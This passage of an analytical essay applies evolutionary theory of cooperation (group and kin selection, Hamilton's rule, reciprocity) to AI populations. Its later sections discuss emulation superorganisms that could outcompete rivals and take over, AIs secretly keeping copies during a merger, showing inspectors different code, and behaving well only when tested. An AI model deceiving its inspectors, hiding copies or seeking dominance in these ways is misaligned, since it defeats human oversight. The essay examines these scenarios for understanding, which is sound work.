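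In a simplified version, each haystack has two founders that breed true, and all-cooperator haystacks send out three times as many mice as the rest. If cooperators make up 60% of the founders, 36% of haystacks have two of them, and the cooperators' share among the departing mice is 1.08 / (1.08 + 0.64), or 63%. If they start at 40%, their share falls to 36%. Cooperators spread only if they start above 50%, so a few cannot invade, just as in the stag hunt. However, the model makes the severe assumption that cooperators die out in every mixed haystack before the mice leave. In the two-group example, cooperators lost only one to two percentage points per generation, and mice that left their haystacks early would include many cooperators even from mixed colonies.

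David Sloan Wilson built on that possibility in 1975. His "trait groups" last for only part of a life cycle, as when insect larvae share a pool of water and later fly off. The members affect each other's fitness while they are together, then disperse and mix before new groups form. In Wilson's account, dispersal helps group selection, which it had seemed to hinder, by carrying the surplus cooperators from productive groups into new ones. The condition *b* × (*V*<sub>B</sub> / *V*) > *c* still has to hold each time groups form.

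When trait groups form at random, the condition reduces to *b*/*n* > *c*, so each cooperator gains more fitness from its own cooperation than it loses. Wilson later called such behaviour weak altruism and credited it to group selection, because a cooperator still does worse than the defectors in its own group. A critic can call the same behaviour self-interest, because the cooperator would lose fitness by stopping. Both would agree on which type spreads, so part of the dispute was about terminology.

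Scientific American's *Individual versus Group in Natural Selection* describes how David Sloan Wilson and the unrelated biologist E. O. Wilson later revived group selection as multilevel selection theory, in which selection acts on several levels at once. Asked how to add up the effects, Sloan Wilson said that situations have to be examined case by case. In *Beyond formal equivalence*, Martins and Nomura (2026) are still asking what group selection theory explains. The older reasoning also survives. According to *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, microbiologists often explain a social trait by the success of cooperative groups and neglect what happens inside them. The same gap separates the first and second claims about AI.

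In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), Yudkowsky uses the episode as a warning about wishful thinking. He argues that Wynne-Edwards and his allies began with an attractive picture, foxes that spare the rabbits, and then looked for a way evolution could produce it. He accepts that group selection is mathematically possible if the ratio of cost to benefit is smaller than a measure of how closely neighbours resemble each other. This condition has the same form as the one derived above. He thinks real populations rarely meet it, and he adds that observation settled the question, because predators do not restrain their breeding and their prey populations do crash.

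### Groups that grow and split

The two-group example doesn't explain where differences between groups come from. Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak described a simple way they can arise in *Evolution of Cooperation by Multilevel Selection* (2006). In their model, a population is divided into *m* groups of at most *n* members. Members play the prisoner's dilemma within their group, and those with higher payoffs reproduce faster. Offspring stay in the group. When a group exceeds *n* members, it usually loses a random member, but occasionally it splits in two and the new group replaces another group at random. Groups of cooperators grow faster and therefore split more often, so selection between groups arises without any contest between them.

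Traulsen and Nowak found that selection favours cooperators if

*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*.

The condition comes from the chance that a single cooperator's descendants replace a population of defectors. If groups rarely split, one type has nearly always taken over a group before it splits. The cooperator's descendants must therefore first take over their own group of *n*, at a disadvantage of *c*. Their group must then take over a population of *m* groups, with an advantage of *b* − *c* over groups of defectors. When payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, the effect of the disadvantage grows in proportion to *n* and that of the advantage in proportion to *m*. Cooperators therefore come out ahead if *m*(*b* − *c*) > *nc*, which rearranges to *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*.

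| Maximum group size *n* | Number of groups *m* | *b*/*c* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 |

Cooperation evolves more easily in many small groups than in a few large ones. The result assumes that payoffs have little effect on fitness, groups rarely split, *n* and *m* are both large, and nobody moves between groups. "Favours" here means only that a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a mutant with no effect on fitness, whose chance is one in *nm*. With 100 groups of 10, that chance is one in a thousand, so most lone cooperators die out even when the condition holds.

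Migration makes cooperation harder because a defector that enters a group of cooperators may take it over. In Traulsen and Nowak's extension of the model, the condition becomes *b*/*c* > 1 + *z* + *n*/*m*, where *z* is the average number of migrants a group sends out during its lifetime. With 100 groups of 10, an average of five migrants per group raises the required *b*/*c* from 1.1 to 6.1.

A simulation that Yudkowsky cites illustrates the effect of more migration between groups. Groups have 25 members, cooperating reduces an individual's fitness by 3%, and a group of pure cooperators is twice as fit as a group of pure defectors. Newcomers from other groups replace 20% of the individuals that die. Cooperators survive under these conditions, but only alongside defectors. Defectors take over completely if the group size doubles to 50 or the fitness reduction rises to 6%, and they take over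 or nearly do so if the benefit halves. Yudkowsky adds that once the reduction exceeds 10%, groups can have only about five members.

### Groups that do best with some defectors

The discussion so far has assumed that a group always does better with more cooperators. In some tasks, though, a few cooperators are enough and further contributions are wasted. *Beneficial laggards* models a public goods game in which the benefit depends on whether enough members contribute. Selection within and between groups can then lead to a stable mix of cooperators and free riders, in which the free riders help their group by keeping it from investing too much.

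Daniel Cooney found that even very strong between-group selection need not push groups to the mixture of cooperators and defectors that is best for them. In *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (2018), he models a very large number of large groups. Defectors spread inside each group according to the replicator equation. Each group also copies itself at a rate that rises with its members' average payoff, and every copy replaces a random group. *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (2021), by Cooney and Yoichiro Mori, uses a single number, λ, for the relative strength of between-group and within-group competition.

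In some prisoner's dilemmas, a group earns more with some defectors than with none. In one example, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator loses 1. A mixed pair therefore earns 6 in total, while two cooperators earn only 4. If a share *x* of a group cooperates, its average payoff is 6*x* − 4*x*², which peaks at 2.25 with 75% cooperators. A group of only cooperators averages 2.

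As λ grows without limit in this game, the most common groups approach 50% cooperators and their average payoff approaches 2. They never reach 75% cooperators, which would give the highest payoff. Every mixed group loses cooperators over time, so a group with 75% today descends from groups with more, and its distant ancestors consisted almost entirely of cooperators. Throughout that time its lineage multiplied at the rate of an all-cooperator group, whose payoff is 2. Groups at 75% multiply faster, but they soon lose more cooperators, and only groups close to full cooperation can keep replacing them. In the long run the average payoff therefore can't exceed that of an all-cooperator group, and 50% is the only other proportion of cooperators that yields 2.

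The gap widens as the best mixture moves further from full cooperation. If the average payoff followed the same kind of curve but peaked at 60% cooperators, the most common groups would approach only 20%. When groups do best with cooperators alone, as in the game defined by *b* and *c*, strong enough competition between groups brings the population arbitrarily close to full cooperation.

These models leave out anything that holds defectors back inside a group, but such mechanisms can add to the effect of group competition. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (2024) cites experiments and simulations in which group selection and repeated interactions between individuals together sustained cooperation when neither could alone.

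### When groups can exploit other groups

Cooperation may also benefit neighbouring groups instead of the cooperating group. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026) examined this harder case in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, placing 1,000 groups of about 100 individuals on a ring. Individuals can cooperate to any degree between 0 and 1, and the less cooperative reproduce faster within each group. The groups also play a prisoner's dilemma, in which a group's payoff is 2.5 times the average cooperation of its two neighbours, minus its own average cooperation. Groups with high payoffs split, and one half replaces a neighbouring group.

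If groups met at random, cooperation would lose at both levels. On the ring it can survive, but the outcome depends on which group replaces which. Cooperation disappeared when successful groups from anywhere on the ring split and replaced a random neighbour, even without selection inside the groups. The most successful groups sit among other cooperative groups, so their offspring mostly replace cooperators. Cooperation survived when replacement depended on how two neighbours compared. In one case, the splitting group replaced the worse of its two neighbours. In the other, a group died and the better of its two neighbours filled the gap, and cooperation survived even if groups died at random.

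Cooperation also reaches higher levels when a group splits so that one half gets more of the cooperators, which makes the two new groups differ more from each other. In a version with 2,500 groups on a square grid and a benefit of 4.5, average cooperation settled at 0.59, and at 0.51 when selection inside groups was twice as strong. These levels are roughly half the maximum, and individuals inside the groups still varied widely in how much they contributed.

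### Beetles selected by the group

Experimenters can create the conditions for group selection in the laboratory. Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, did this with red flour beetles. Every 37 days he counted the adults in each of many small populations, then founded the next set from the largest populations in one treatment and from the smallest in another. A control series had no selection between populations, so he could see the effect of selection within them.

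In the controls, the average population shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50 over nine intervals. Selection within populations evidently favoured beetles that kept numbers down. Selection between populations still took effect within three or four generations, and the selected lines sometimes differed from the controls by more than 200%.

Yudkowsky uses this experiment to argue against Wynne-Edwards. Selecting for small populations produced adults that ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than beetles that restrained their breeding. Yudkowsky omits that Wade also selected for large populations, and that changes in fertility and development contributed to the result. But he is right that selection between groups favours any trait that helps a group meet the criterion for selection. Wade's criterion was the number of adults, which cannibalism can keep low. The experiment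 therefore supports the power of group selection but undermines the belief that it will produce kind behaviour.

Goodnight lists twelve laboratory studies of group selection, on animals, plants and microbes, all of which found a significant response. The responses were usually larger than the classic models predicted. One reason Wade suggested is that most models assumed that members of the surviving groups mix before they form new ones, whereas Wade took the founders of each new population from a single old one. Taking founders from a single population preserves the variance between groups in the Price equation.

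Wade's other reason was that selection between groups can act on how individuals affect each other. Goodnight tested this with communities of two beetle species. He selected whole communities for population size or emigration in either species, and all four traits responded. When he separated the species, the differences between the selected lines disappeared. When he paired a selected species with unselected beetles of the other species, the differences in emigration returned but those in population size did not. Population size must have depended on how the two selected species had changed in relation to each other, which selection on individual beetles could not have acted on.

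These experiments are better evidence of what group selection can do than of how often it happens. In his study of thale cress, for instance, Goodnight discarded six of every nine populations in each generation. Wild populations rarely die out at that rate.

### Hens that share a cage

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorn hens. Hens that share a cage may peck each other to death, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. A breeder who picks the best layer from each cage may well pick a hen that succeeds at her cagemates' expense. Muir instead housed each cockerel's daughters together and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group did.

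| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation. By the sixth, selected hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens kept alone, 9.1% of which died in a year. Muir concluded that beak trimming might no longer be necessary. The report gives no figures for unselected hens in shared cages in the same years, so other causes could explain part of the improvement, though hardly all of such a large fall in mortality.

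Of the experiments described here, Muir's is the closest to Molloy's plan for breeding friendly AIs, although Muir selected groups and Molloy proposed selecting individuals. It worked partly because cagemates were sisters or half-sisters, so much of the genetic variance was between cages. Muir also controlled which families reproduced, so a hen could not spread more of her genes by harming her own group.

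### Bacteria that help each other to survive an antibiotic

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler engineered two strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* to measure defectors gaining inside a group while cooperators gain overall. The beetle and hen studies did not measure this directly. Producers make a signal molecule that passes freely between cells and switches on a gene for resistance to the antibiotic chloramphenicol. Non-producers carry the same resistance gene but don't make the signal, so they rely on the producers around them. The producers also glow green, which lets a machine count them.

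The researchers mixed the strains in twelve proportions, from no producers to all producers, and grew each mixture in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Non-producers outgrew producers in the mixtures, but cultures that started with more producers grew much larger. Across 21 trials, the correlation between a culture's initial share of producers and its final size was 0.988. The researchers then pooled the ten mixed cultures from each trial. In the 19 trials where they measured the pools, the overall share of producers had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points. This rise matches the two-group example, and the growth of the separate cultures predicted it.

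The researchers had set the differences between groups in that experiment by hand, but next they let chance create them. They diluted an even mixture so strongly that each of 288 small wells received only a few cells, let these multiply without the antibiotic, and then added the antibiotic and let the cultures grow. With few enough founders, the overall share of producers again rose. The team then started with only 10% producers and repeated the procedure, pooling and diluting all the wells after each round. With an average of two to three founders per well, producers made up more than 95% of the population after five rounds.

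The Price equation explains why so few founders are needed. With two or three founders per well on average, about half the variance is between wells, compared with 0.5 per cent when wells have 200 founders. Non-producers kept their advantage inside mixed wells, but many wells contained no non-producers.

The length of each round also matters. If the cultures grow until they run out of food, a culture that began with 20% producers ends up about as large as one that began with 80%, and the cooperative groups lose their advantage. The groups have to be pooled while they still differ in size. Chuang and colleagues diluted the population and started new groups on schedule, using a pipette. In a wild population, some natural process has to do the same, or cooperators have to end up together for some other reason.

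## How cooperators come to meet other cooperators

Cooperators lose under random mixing because they and defectors receive help equally often, but only cooperators give up fitness to provide it. For such help to spread, cooperators must receive more of it than defectors do. In a game played in pairs, they must therefore meet each other more often than they would by chance. Biologists call this assortment and measure it by relatedness, written *r*.

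### Hamilton's rule

Suppose that a share *p* of a population cooperates and that individuals play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. With probability *r*, something brings a player together with a partner of its own type. Otherwise its partner is a random member of the population. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. Their average payoffs are

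*f*<sub>C</sub> = *b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] − *c* and *f*<sub>D</sub> = *b*(1 − *r*)*p*.

The difference between them is *rb* − *c*, so cooperators increase when

*rb* > *c*.

W. D. Hamilton published this condition, known as Hamilton's rule, in 1964. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, *r* must exceed one third. The table shows what happens when 10% of the population cooperates.

| | *r* = 0 | *r* = 1/8 | *r* = 1/2 |
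|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator | 10% | 21% | 55% |
| Chance that a defector meets a cooperator | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Average payoff to cooperators | −0.70 | −0.36 | 0.65 |
| Average payoff to defectors | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The share *p* cancels out of the difference, so in this game the same amount of assortment that lets a few cooperators invade also lets a population of cooperators keep defectors out.

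Relatedness, *r*, is always relative to the population. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, writes it as the covariance between an individual's score for the trait and its partner's, divided by the variance of the trait. If everyone is equally likely to meet a cooperator, *r* is zero, however much they resemble each other in other ways. For groups, the share of the variance that lies between groups plays the same role.

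### Relatives and neighbours

Kinship is the most familiar source of assortment. If an animal carries a rare gene, a full sibling has an even chance of having inherited it from the same parent. Hamilton's values for relatedness are 1 for clones, one half for full siblings, one quarter for half-siblings and one eighth for cousins. Suppose a ground squirrel's warning call lowers its own fitness by 1 unit and raises its neighbours' fitness by 3 in total. Genes for calling then spread if the neighbours are its full sisters but not if they are its cousins. The squirrel doesn't have to know who its relatives are, as long as they live nearby.

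Kin selection can even favour a gene that makes some of its carriers sterile. *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* explains how this works in ants, termites and some bees and wasps, whose workers give up reproduction to help others reproduce. Workers that carry the gene can make up for having no offspring by helping relatives that also carry it and do reproduce.

Inclusive fitness is Hamilton's name for the quantity that selection increases. It includes an individual's effects on its own reproduction and, weighted by *r*, on the reproduction of others, but not the help the individual receives from relatives. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, illustrate the error of including that help with full siblings who can help each other, where *b* = 1.5 and *c* = 1. Giving help changes inclusive fitness by 0.5 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.25, so selection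 works against it. Adding the 0.75 that the helper can expect from its siblings raises the total to 0.5, and selection seems to favour helping. But this counts the same extra offspring twice, once for the giver and once for the receiver.

Many organisms stay close to where they were born, so the neighbours they might help are mostly relatives. But these neighbours also compete with each other, which can cancel the benefit of helping. If an island has room for 100 adults and nobody ever leaves, help that doubles the number of young does not raise the number of adults. The extra young only take the places of other young, who are just as closely related to the helper.

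In 1992, Peter Taylor showed that competition can exactly cancel the gain from living among relatives, even when some of the young leave. In his model, groups have a fixed size and the adults die before the young take their places. When fewer young leave, relatedness within groups rises, but so does competition between relatives, and the two effects offset each other. Costly help is therefore no more likely to spread than if all the young scattered at random.

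Wild and West's model of pairs in a population with limited mixing makes the size of the effect visible. If the benefits simply add up, their condition for cooperation is

*r*(*b* − *L*) > *c* + *L*, where *L* = (1 − *m*)(*b* − *c*)/2.

Here *m* runs from almost 0 (hardly any mixing) to 1 (complete mixing), and *L* is the loss through local competition. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, cooperation needs an *r* above one third under complete mixing and above 0.6 when *m* is one half. As *m* approaches 0, the required *r* approaches 1, its maximum. Local competition cancels less of the benefit of cooperating if groups can expand into empty land or if related individuals move away together.

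In 2004, three biologists at Edinburgh and Bath tested the effects of relatedness and the scale of competition separately. The two are hard to separate in nature because when organisms stay put, relatedness rises and competition becomes more local. The researchers used the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, whose cooperators make a green substance that collects iron. Defectors don't make it and are white, so the researchers could tell the two types apart. Each population consisted of 12 tubes and began with equal numbers of both types. The researchers started each tube from one clone for high relatedness and from two for low relatedness. For global competition, they pooled the tubes after each round and took the next founders from the pool, so tubes with more growth supplied more founders. For local competition, they took the same number of founders from every tube.

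After six rounds, or about 42 generations, cooperators had become more common only in the treatment with high relatedness and global competition. Of the other three treatments, they had become rarer in two, and their share had not changed significantly in the third. Relatedness also made less difference when competition was local. A tube of cooperators still grew better than a tube of defectors, but it did not supply more founders for the next round.

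### Networks

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied assortment on a fixed network. Every individual has *k* neighbours, plays the prisoner's dilemma with each of them and adds up the payoffs. Then a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness, which Ohtsuki and Nowak call death-birth updating. Selection favours cooperators if

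*b*/*c* > *k*.

Offspring settle next to their parents, so neighbours tend to be alike. When a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place, and payoffs have little effect on fitness, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, whatever the number of neighbours *k*. The extra neighbour gives it an additional benefit *b*, but it loses *c* for each of its *k* neighbours, so it has the higher payoff only if *b* is larger than *kc*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, selection favours cooperators on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a square grid, where everyone has four.

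The rule assumes a population much larger than *k*, weak selection and a network that never changes. Even when selection favours cooperators, a lone cooperator usually dies out, as in Traulsen and Nowak's model of splitting groups. The rule also depends on the order of births and deaths. If players imitate successful neighbours but may also keep their own strategy, *b*/*c* must exceed *k* + 2. If the fittest individuals reproduce first and each newborn replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperators, because, as in Taylor's problem, a successful cooperator mostly displaces the cooperators around it.

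Real networks are less regular. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) allows links of different strength and replaces *k* with an "effective degree", a measure of how many neighbours an individual effectively has. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* cites work in which cooperators survived much better when some individuals had many more contacts than others, even under strong selection. But in the basic model, a cooperator with a thousand partners, which is not many for a program on the internet, would need a benefit more than a thousand times the cost.

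### Markers and counterfeits

Cooperators could also find each other by a visible sign. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a recognisable trait and makes them help others who have it. Richard Dawkins later suggested a green beard as the trait, and biologists now call such genes greenbeards. As *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out, they can make *r* positive without any kinship. Two strangers with green beards have a relatedness of 1 for this purpose, even if they share nothing else.

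This mechanism is vulnerable to mutants that keep the beard but stop helping. They still receive help from bearded cooperators, so false beards spread. Eventually cooperators can no longer use the beard to recognise each other, and *r* falls to zero although everyone still looks the same.

A marker is harder to fake when it is part of the help itself. In brewer's yeast, cells with an active *FLO1* gene make a protein that sticks them together in clumps, which protect the cells inside from toxins. A cell can't easily display this marker without helping, because the same protein does both. Cells that don't make the protein stick less well and tend to end up on the outside of the clump.

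### Starting each group from one cell

Most animals and plants begin life as a single cell. Barring new mutations, all the cells of such a body are clones, so almost all the genetic variation lies between bodies. A mutant cell that multiplies at the expense of its neighbours, as in cancer, may spread for a time but usually dies with the body. If the mutation gets into an egg or sperm, it can end up in every cell of a new body, where there are no cooperators left to exploit. *Myxococcus* is more exposed to defectors because its fruiting bodies form when separate cells gather, and some of those cells may be defectors.

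In 2014, Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues reported an experiment on what happens to such defectors when groups of cells reproduce. Cooperators of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* secrete a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface of the broth, where there is oxygen. Mutants that make no glue save the resources needed to produce it, but they weaken the mat until it sinks. The researchers propagated mats through two different life cycles. In one, they removed the defectors and founded new mats from cooperators. In the other, they started from the defectors, and a new mat formed only if some of the defectors' descendants mutated back into cooperators. Lines that failed to complete a cycle died out, and the researchers replaced them with copies of surviving lines.

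The second life cycle changed the bacteria more. They evolved a genetic switch between the two types, and the fitness of the groups became decoupled from the fitness of their cells. Neither happened when the researchers removed the defectors. Purging defectors can therefore preserve cooperation without making the group much more like an organism. A group that depends on its defectors for reproduction, however, may turn them into something like egg cells. In both cycles, the experimenters decided how a group could reproduce.

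### Are kin selection and group selection the same?

A biologist can explain all these cases either by adding up an individual's effects on itself and, weighted by *r*, on others, or by comparing selection within groups with selection between them. When *b* and *c* are constants, both methods give the same answer. *Price's equation made clear* therefore treats kin selection and group selection as two ways of thinking about a single process, and concludes that the long debate between their supporters was "largely over nothing".

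That debate had flared up again in 2010, when *The Evolution of Eusociality* (Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, 2010) challenged the usual explanation of insect colonies with sterile workers. According to Harvard Gazette's *The ties that bind* (2010), its models showed that ordinary natural selection was enough and kin selection theory unnecessary. Woodford (2019) recounts in *Evaluating inclusive fitness* that the article caused a particular stir because E. O. Wilson had once been a leading supporter of Hamilton's theory, and that 137 biologists signed one of the critical replies. Another reply, by Boomsma, Beekman and colleagues (2011), stated its main claim in its title, *Only full-sibling families evolved eusociality*.

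Van Veelen quotes Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson as saying that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds", while their critics thought inclusive fitness was as general as the genetic theory of natural selection itself. Both sides could make these claims because they defined *b* and *c* differently. If *b* and *c* are fixed effects of an act, the rule can fail when the effect depends on what others do. The critics defined them as the slopes of a linear regression of offspring number on the individual's own trait and its partner's. With these slopes, the rule always gives the correct direction of selection. But Allen (2025) objects in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* that the slopes can be calculated only after we know how the trait changed, so the rule predicts nothing new.

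The stag hunt shows the difference. A hare is worth 1, and a stag is worth 3 to each of two partners. Under random mixing, the regression gives a "cost" of 1 − 3*p*, where *p* is the share of stag hunters. This cost is 1 when stag hunters are rare and −2 when everyone hunts stag. The rule still correctly predicts that stag hunting spreads when *p* is above one third, but the cost now depends on how common stag hunters are, not just on stag hunting itself.

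Van Veelen proposes to choose the terms of the rule to fit the game. For a game in which both partners' choices interact, his general rule becomes

*r*<sub>0,1</sub>*b*<sub>0,1</sub> + *r*<sub>1,1</sub>*b*<sub>1,1</sub> > *c*.

The first term is the ordinary one from Hamilton's rule. In the second, *b*<sub>1,1</sub> is the extra benefit when both cooperate, and *r*<sub>1,1</sub> equals (1 − *r*)*p* + *r*. In the stag hunt, the ordinary benefit is always zero, the extra benefit is always 3 and the cost is always 1, so stag hunters increase when (1 − *r*)*p* + *r* is above one third. If partners meet at random, *p* has to be above one third, as before. If *r* itself is above one third, even the first few stag hunters spread. Allen thinks this describes selection better than a straight line does, though it still doesn't predict the outcome from data on a single generation.

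Defenders of inclusive fitness reply that they can handle such cases too. Wild and West list several methods, including adding a term to Hamilton's rule and assuming that selection is weak. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* accepts that inclusive fitness is undefined to the extent that effects are not additive, but recommends it as an approximation.

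In *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (2020), van Veelen also distinguished kin selection from Hamilton's rule, which the debate tended to mix up. Hamilton's rule is a formula that may or may not correctly describe kin selection, a process that requires individuals to be alike because they inherited the same thing from a common ancestor. He denies that all group selection is kin selection, because people who share a norm and seek each other out may form successful groups without being kin.

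It is less clear how much this matters for insects. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, examined the 2010 model and found that it neither refuted kin selection nor offered new insights. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, accused them of distorting the model. According to Queller and colleagues, Nowak and Allen did not deny that relatedness matters, but meant that when it is high and constant, other factors decide which species evolve workers. Queller and colleagues thought this was obvious from Hamilton's rule.

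The dispute over Hamilton's rule matters less to the claim about AI than its intensity suggests. Neither side has found a way for help to spread when partners meet at random and helping always leaves the helper worse off on balance. But the critics are right that *r* alone may not determine whether cooperation spreads, since in games like the stag hunt the starting share of cooperators also matters.

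### Copies of one mind

Software can have more assortment than any animal family. In a population that contains several different programs, exact copies of one program have a relatedness of 1, and selection favours help between them whenever *b* exceeds *c*. But developers may retrain a copy, or it may accumulate memories that change how it behaves. If the change makes it a defector, it is no longer related to the others with respect to cooperation, even if the rest of its code is identical. Similarly, the *Myxococcus* defector differed from its cooperative ancestor by only 14 mutations.

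High relatedness alone also does not make copies help each other. If a program's goal is to preserve itself, two copies of it have different goals, because each aims to preserve a different copy. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered how emulations might overcome this problem. Emulations are computer models that reproduce the workings of individual human brains. He expected competition to favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

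Shulman's argument begins with productivity. An emulation's owner could save its state when it is rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. He thought this could multiply output several times over. Owners could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. An emulation that cares about its own survival would resist deletion, but a member of a superorganism would accept it. Some people might already be willing to accept deletion, either because they would regard a copy as themselves or because they would die for a cause.

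The same procedure would keep the copies alike. Examiners could test a saved state thoroughly for loyalty, and every copy would begin with the motives they found. Deleting copies after a limited time would give their values little time to drift. This is even stricter than founding each group from a single cell, because it removes new variation within the group every few hours while leaving the differences between groups intact.

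Shulman then argued that competition between groups could favour superorganisms. If anyone can copy workers, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running one. Even a modest productivity advantage would then let superorganisms outbid emulations that care about themselves for the hardware they both run on. States that banned superorganisms would fall behind states that did not. Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagined a first strike that destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. Individuals who value their own lives would consider this a catastrophe, while a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies.

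The plan fails if individual copies gain control over copying and deletion. A copy that avoids deletion leaves more copies than one that accepts it, so selection inside the superorganism works against accepting deletion, the trait that holds the superorganism together. Resetting prevents this only if no copy can escape being reset.

Learning is another difficulty, because a copy that needs months of experience for its job can't return to last year's state every evening. Shulman suggested saving a new state after each period of learning, but each new state may have different motives and needs to be tested again. If the tests miss a flaw, all later copies share it. Shulman worried that competition would push superorganisms to adopt changes that raise productivity at the risk of altering their values. He also thought that a world government strong enough to control the competition could prevent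 superorganisms from taking over, although they might make such a government possible.

### Merging

AIs that are not copies of each other could cooperate by merging. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with what each hides from the other. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have to make sure that the people who run the new company serve its owners. Dai suggested that two AIs could avoid this last problem by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals and transferring everything they own to it. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai thought that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one for this reason.

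Unlike every source of assortment above, a merger leaves no separate parties that could exploit each other. For minds that cannot merge, Dai proposed that each could rewrite itself to pursue a common goal, with a trusted third party checking that it had done so. He noted that this process might stop once only two large groups remain, because there would be no third party left to check them.

A merger can fail because one side cheats during it. An AI that secretly keeps a copy of itself, or some of its resources, gets a share in the new AI's goals and remains free to compete with it. The parties also have to agree on how much weight each side's goals get, and an AI that expects to become much stronger has reason to wait, or to take what it wants without merging. Dai's proposal also requires goals that one can write down and average. He acknowledged that it seems to treat intelligence as the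 pursuit of a fixed goal. Today's AI systems consist of billions of learned numbers and contain no list of goals to average. If the merged AI makes copies of itself and the copies vary, selection among them begins again.

### Reading each other's code

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has suggested, in response to the argument that selection will favour selfish AIs, that AIs could keep their separate goals and still avoid defectors. He argued that groups of altruists can outcompete groups of egoists if they can recognise egoists and keep them out. An egoist can get in by pretending to be an altruist or by being born into the group with a mutation. Thornley considered both less likely among AIs than among animals, because AIs might be able to expose pretenders by reading each other's source code, and an AI would take care that any AI it creates shares its goals.

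How common cooperators must be before they increase depends on how accurately they read their partners. Suppose that AIs meet at random, that a fraction *p* of them are cooperators, and that cooperators help every partner that passes inspection. All cooperators pass, and so does a fraction *e* of defectors. A cooperator then earns *pb* − *c*[*p* + (1 − *p*)*e*] on average and a defector earns *peb*. The table shows the threshold for cooperators to increase, again with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1.

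| Defectors that pass inspection | Cooperators increase if their share is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 67% or more | never |

Inspection does not have to be perfect. If it catches 90% of defectors, cooperators can spread once they make up about one in eighteen of the population. When almost everyone cooperates, cooperators can keep defectors out as long as *b*(1 − *e*) > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule with the detection rate, 1 − *e*, in place of *r*.

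But selection acts on *e* as well. A defector that passes more often receives more help, so the defectors that remain become harder to detect. This is the same problem as the false beard. Inspectors could avoid it if they could read the behaviour itself from the code, as in the yeast, where the marker is also the help. Nobody can do this reliably with present systems, because an enormous set of learned numbers determines the model's behaviour, not the short program that runs it. A model might also cooperate in every situation an inspector tries and defect in one the inspector did not think of.

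An AI could also show others one program and run a different one. Dai preferred mergers because he thought it much harder to prove what code an existing AI is running than to check a new AI while it is being built. Thornley's answer to mutation is also incomplete, because it assumes that AIs control how they reproduce. As long as people retrain and modify the copies, a group of cooperators can acquire a defector that none of its members chose to create.

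## How repetition, reputation, punishment and policing hold defectors down

An AI that fools every inspector still reveals itself when it defects. If its partners remember the defection or tell others, it may lose more help later than it gained by defecting. Leitl relied on this when he expected friendliness to emerge among agents that meet repeatedly. Biologists call help that depends on a partner's past behaviour reciprocity, and it can work between agents that share no genes, code or goals.

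### Playing again with the same partner

Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma, and after each round they play another with probability δ. They play 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or 10 if δ is 0.9. Tit-for-tat, the simplest strategy that uses the past, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round and get (*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) each. A player who always defects gets *b* from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. A rare defector among tit-for-tat players therefore does worse than they do if

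(*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) > *b*, which simplifies to δ > *c*/*b*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, δ must exceed one third. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the chance of another round in place of relatedness. These are the total payoffs when δ is 0.9:

| | The other plays tit-for-tat | The other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | −1 |
| Always defect | 3 | 0 |

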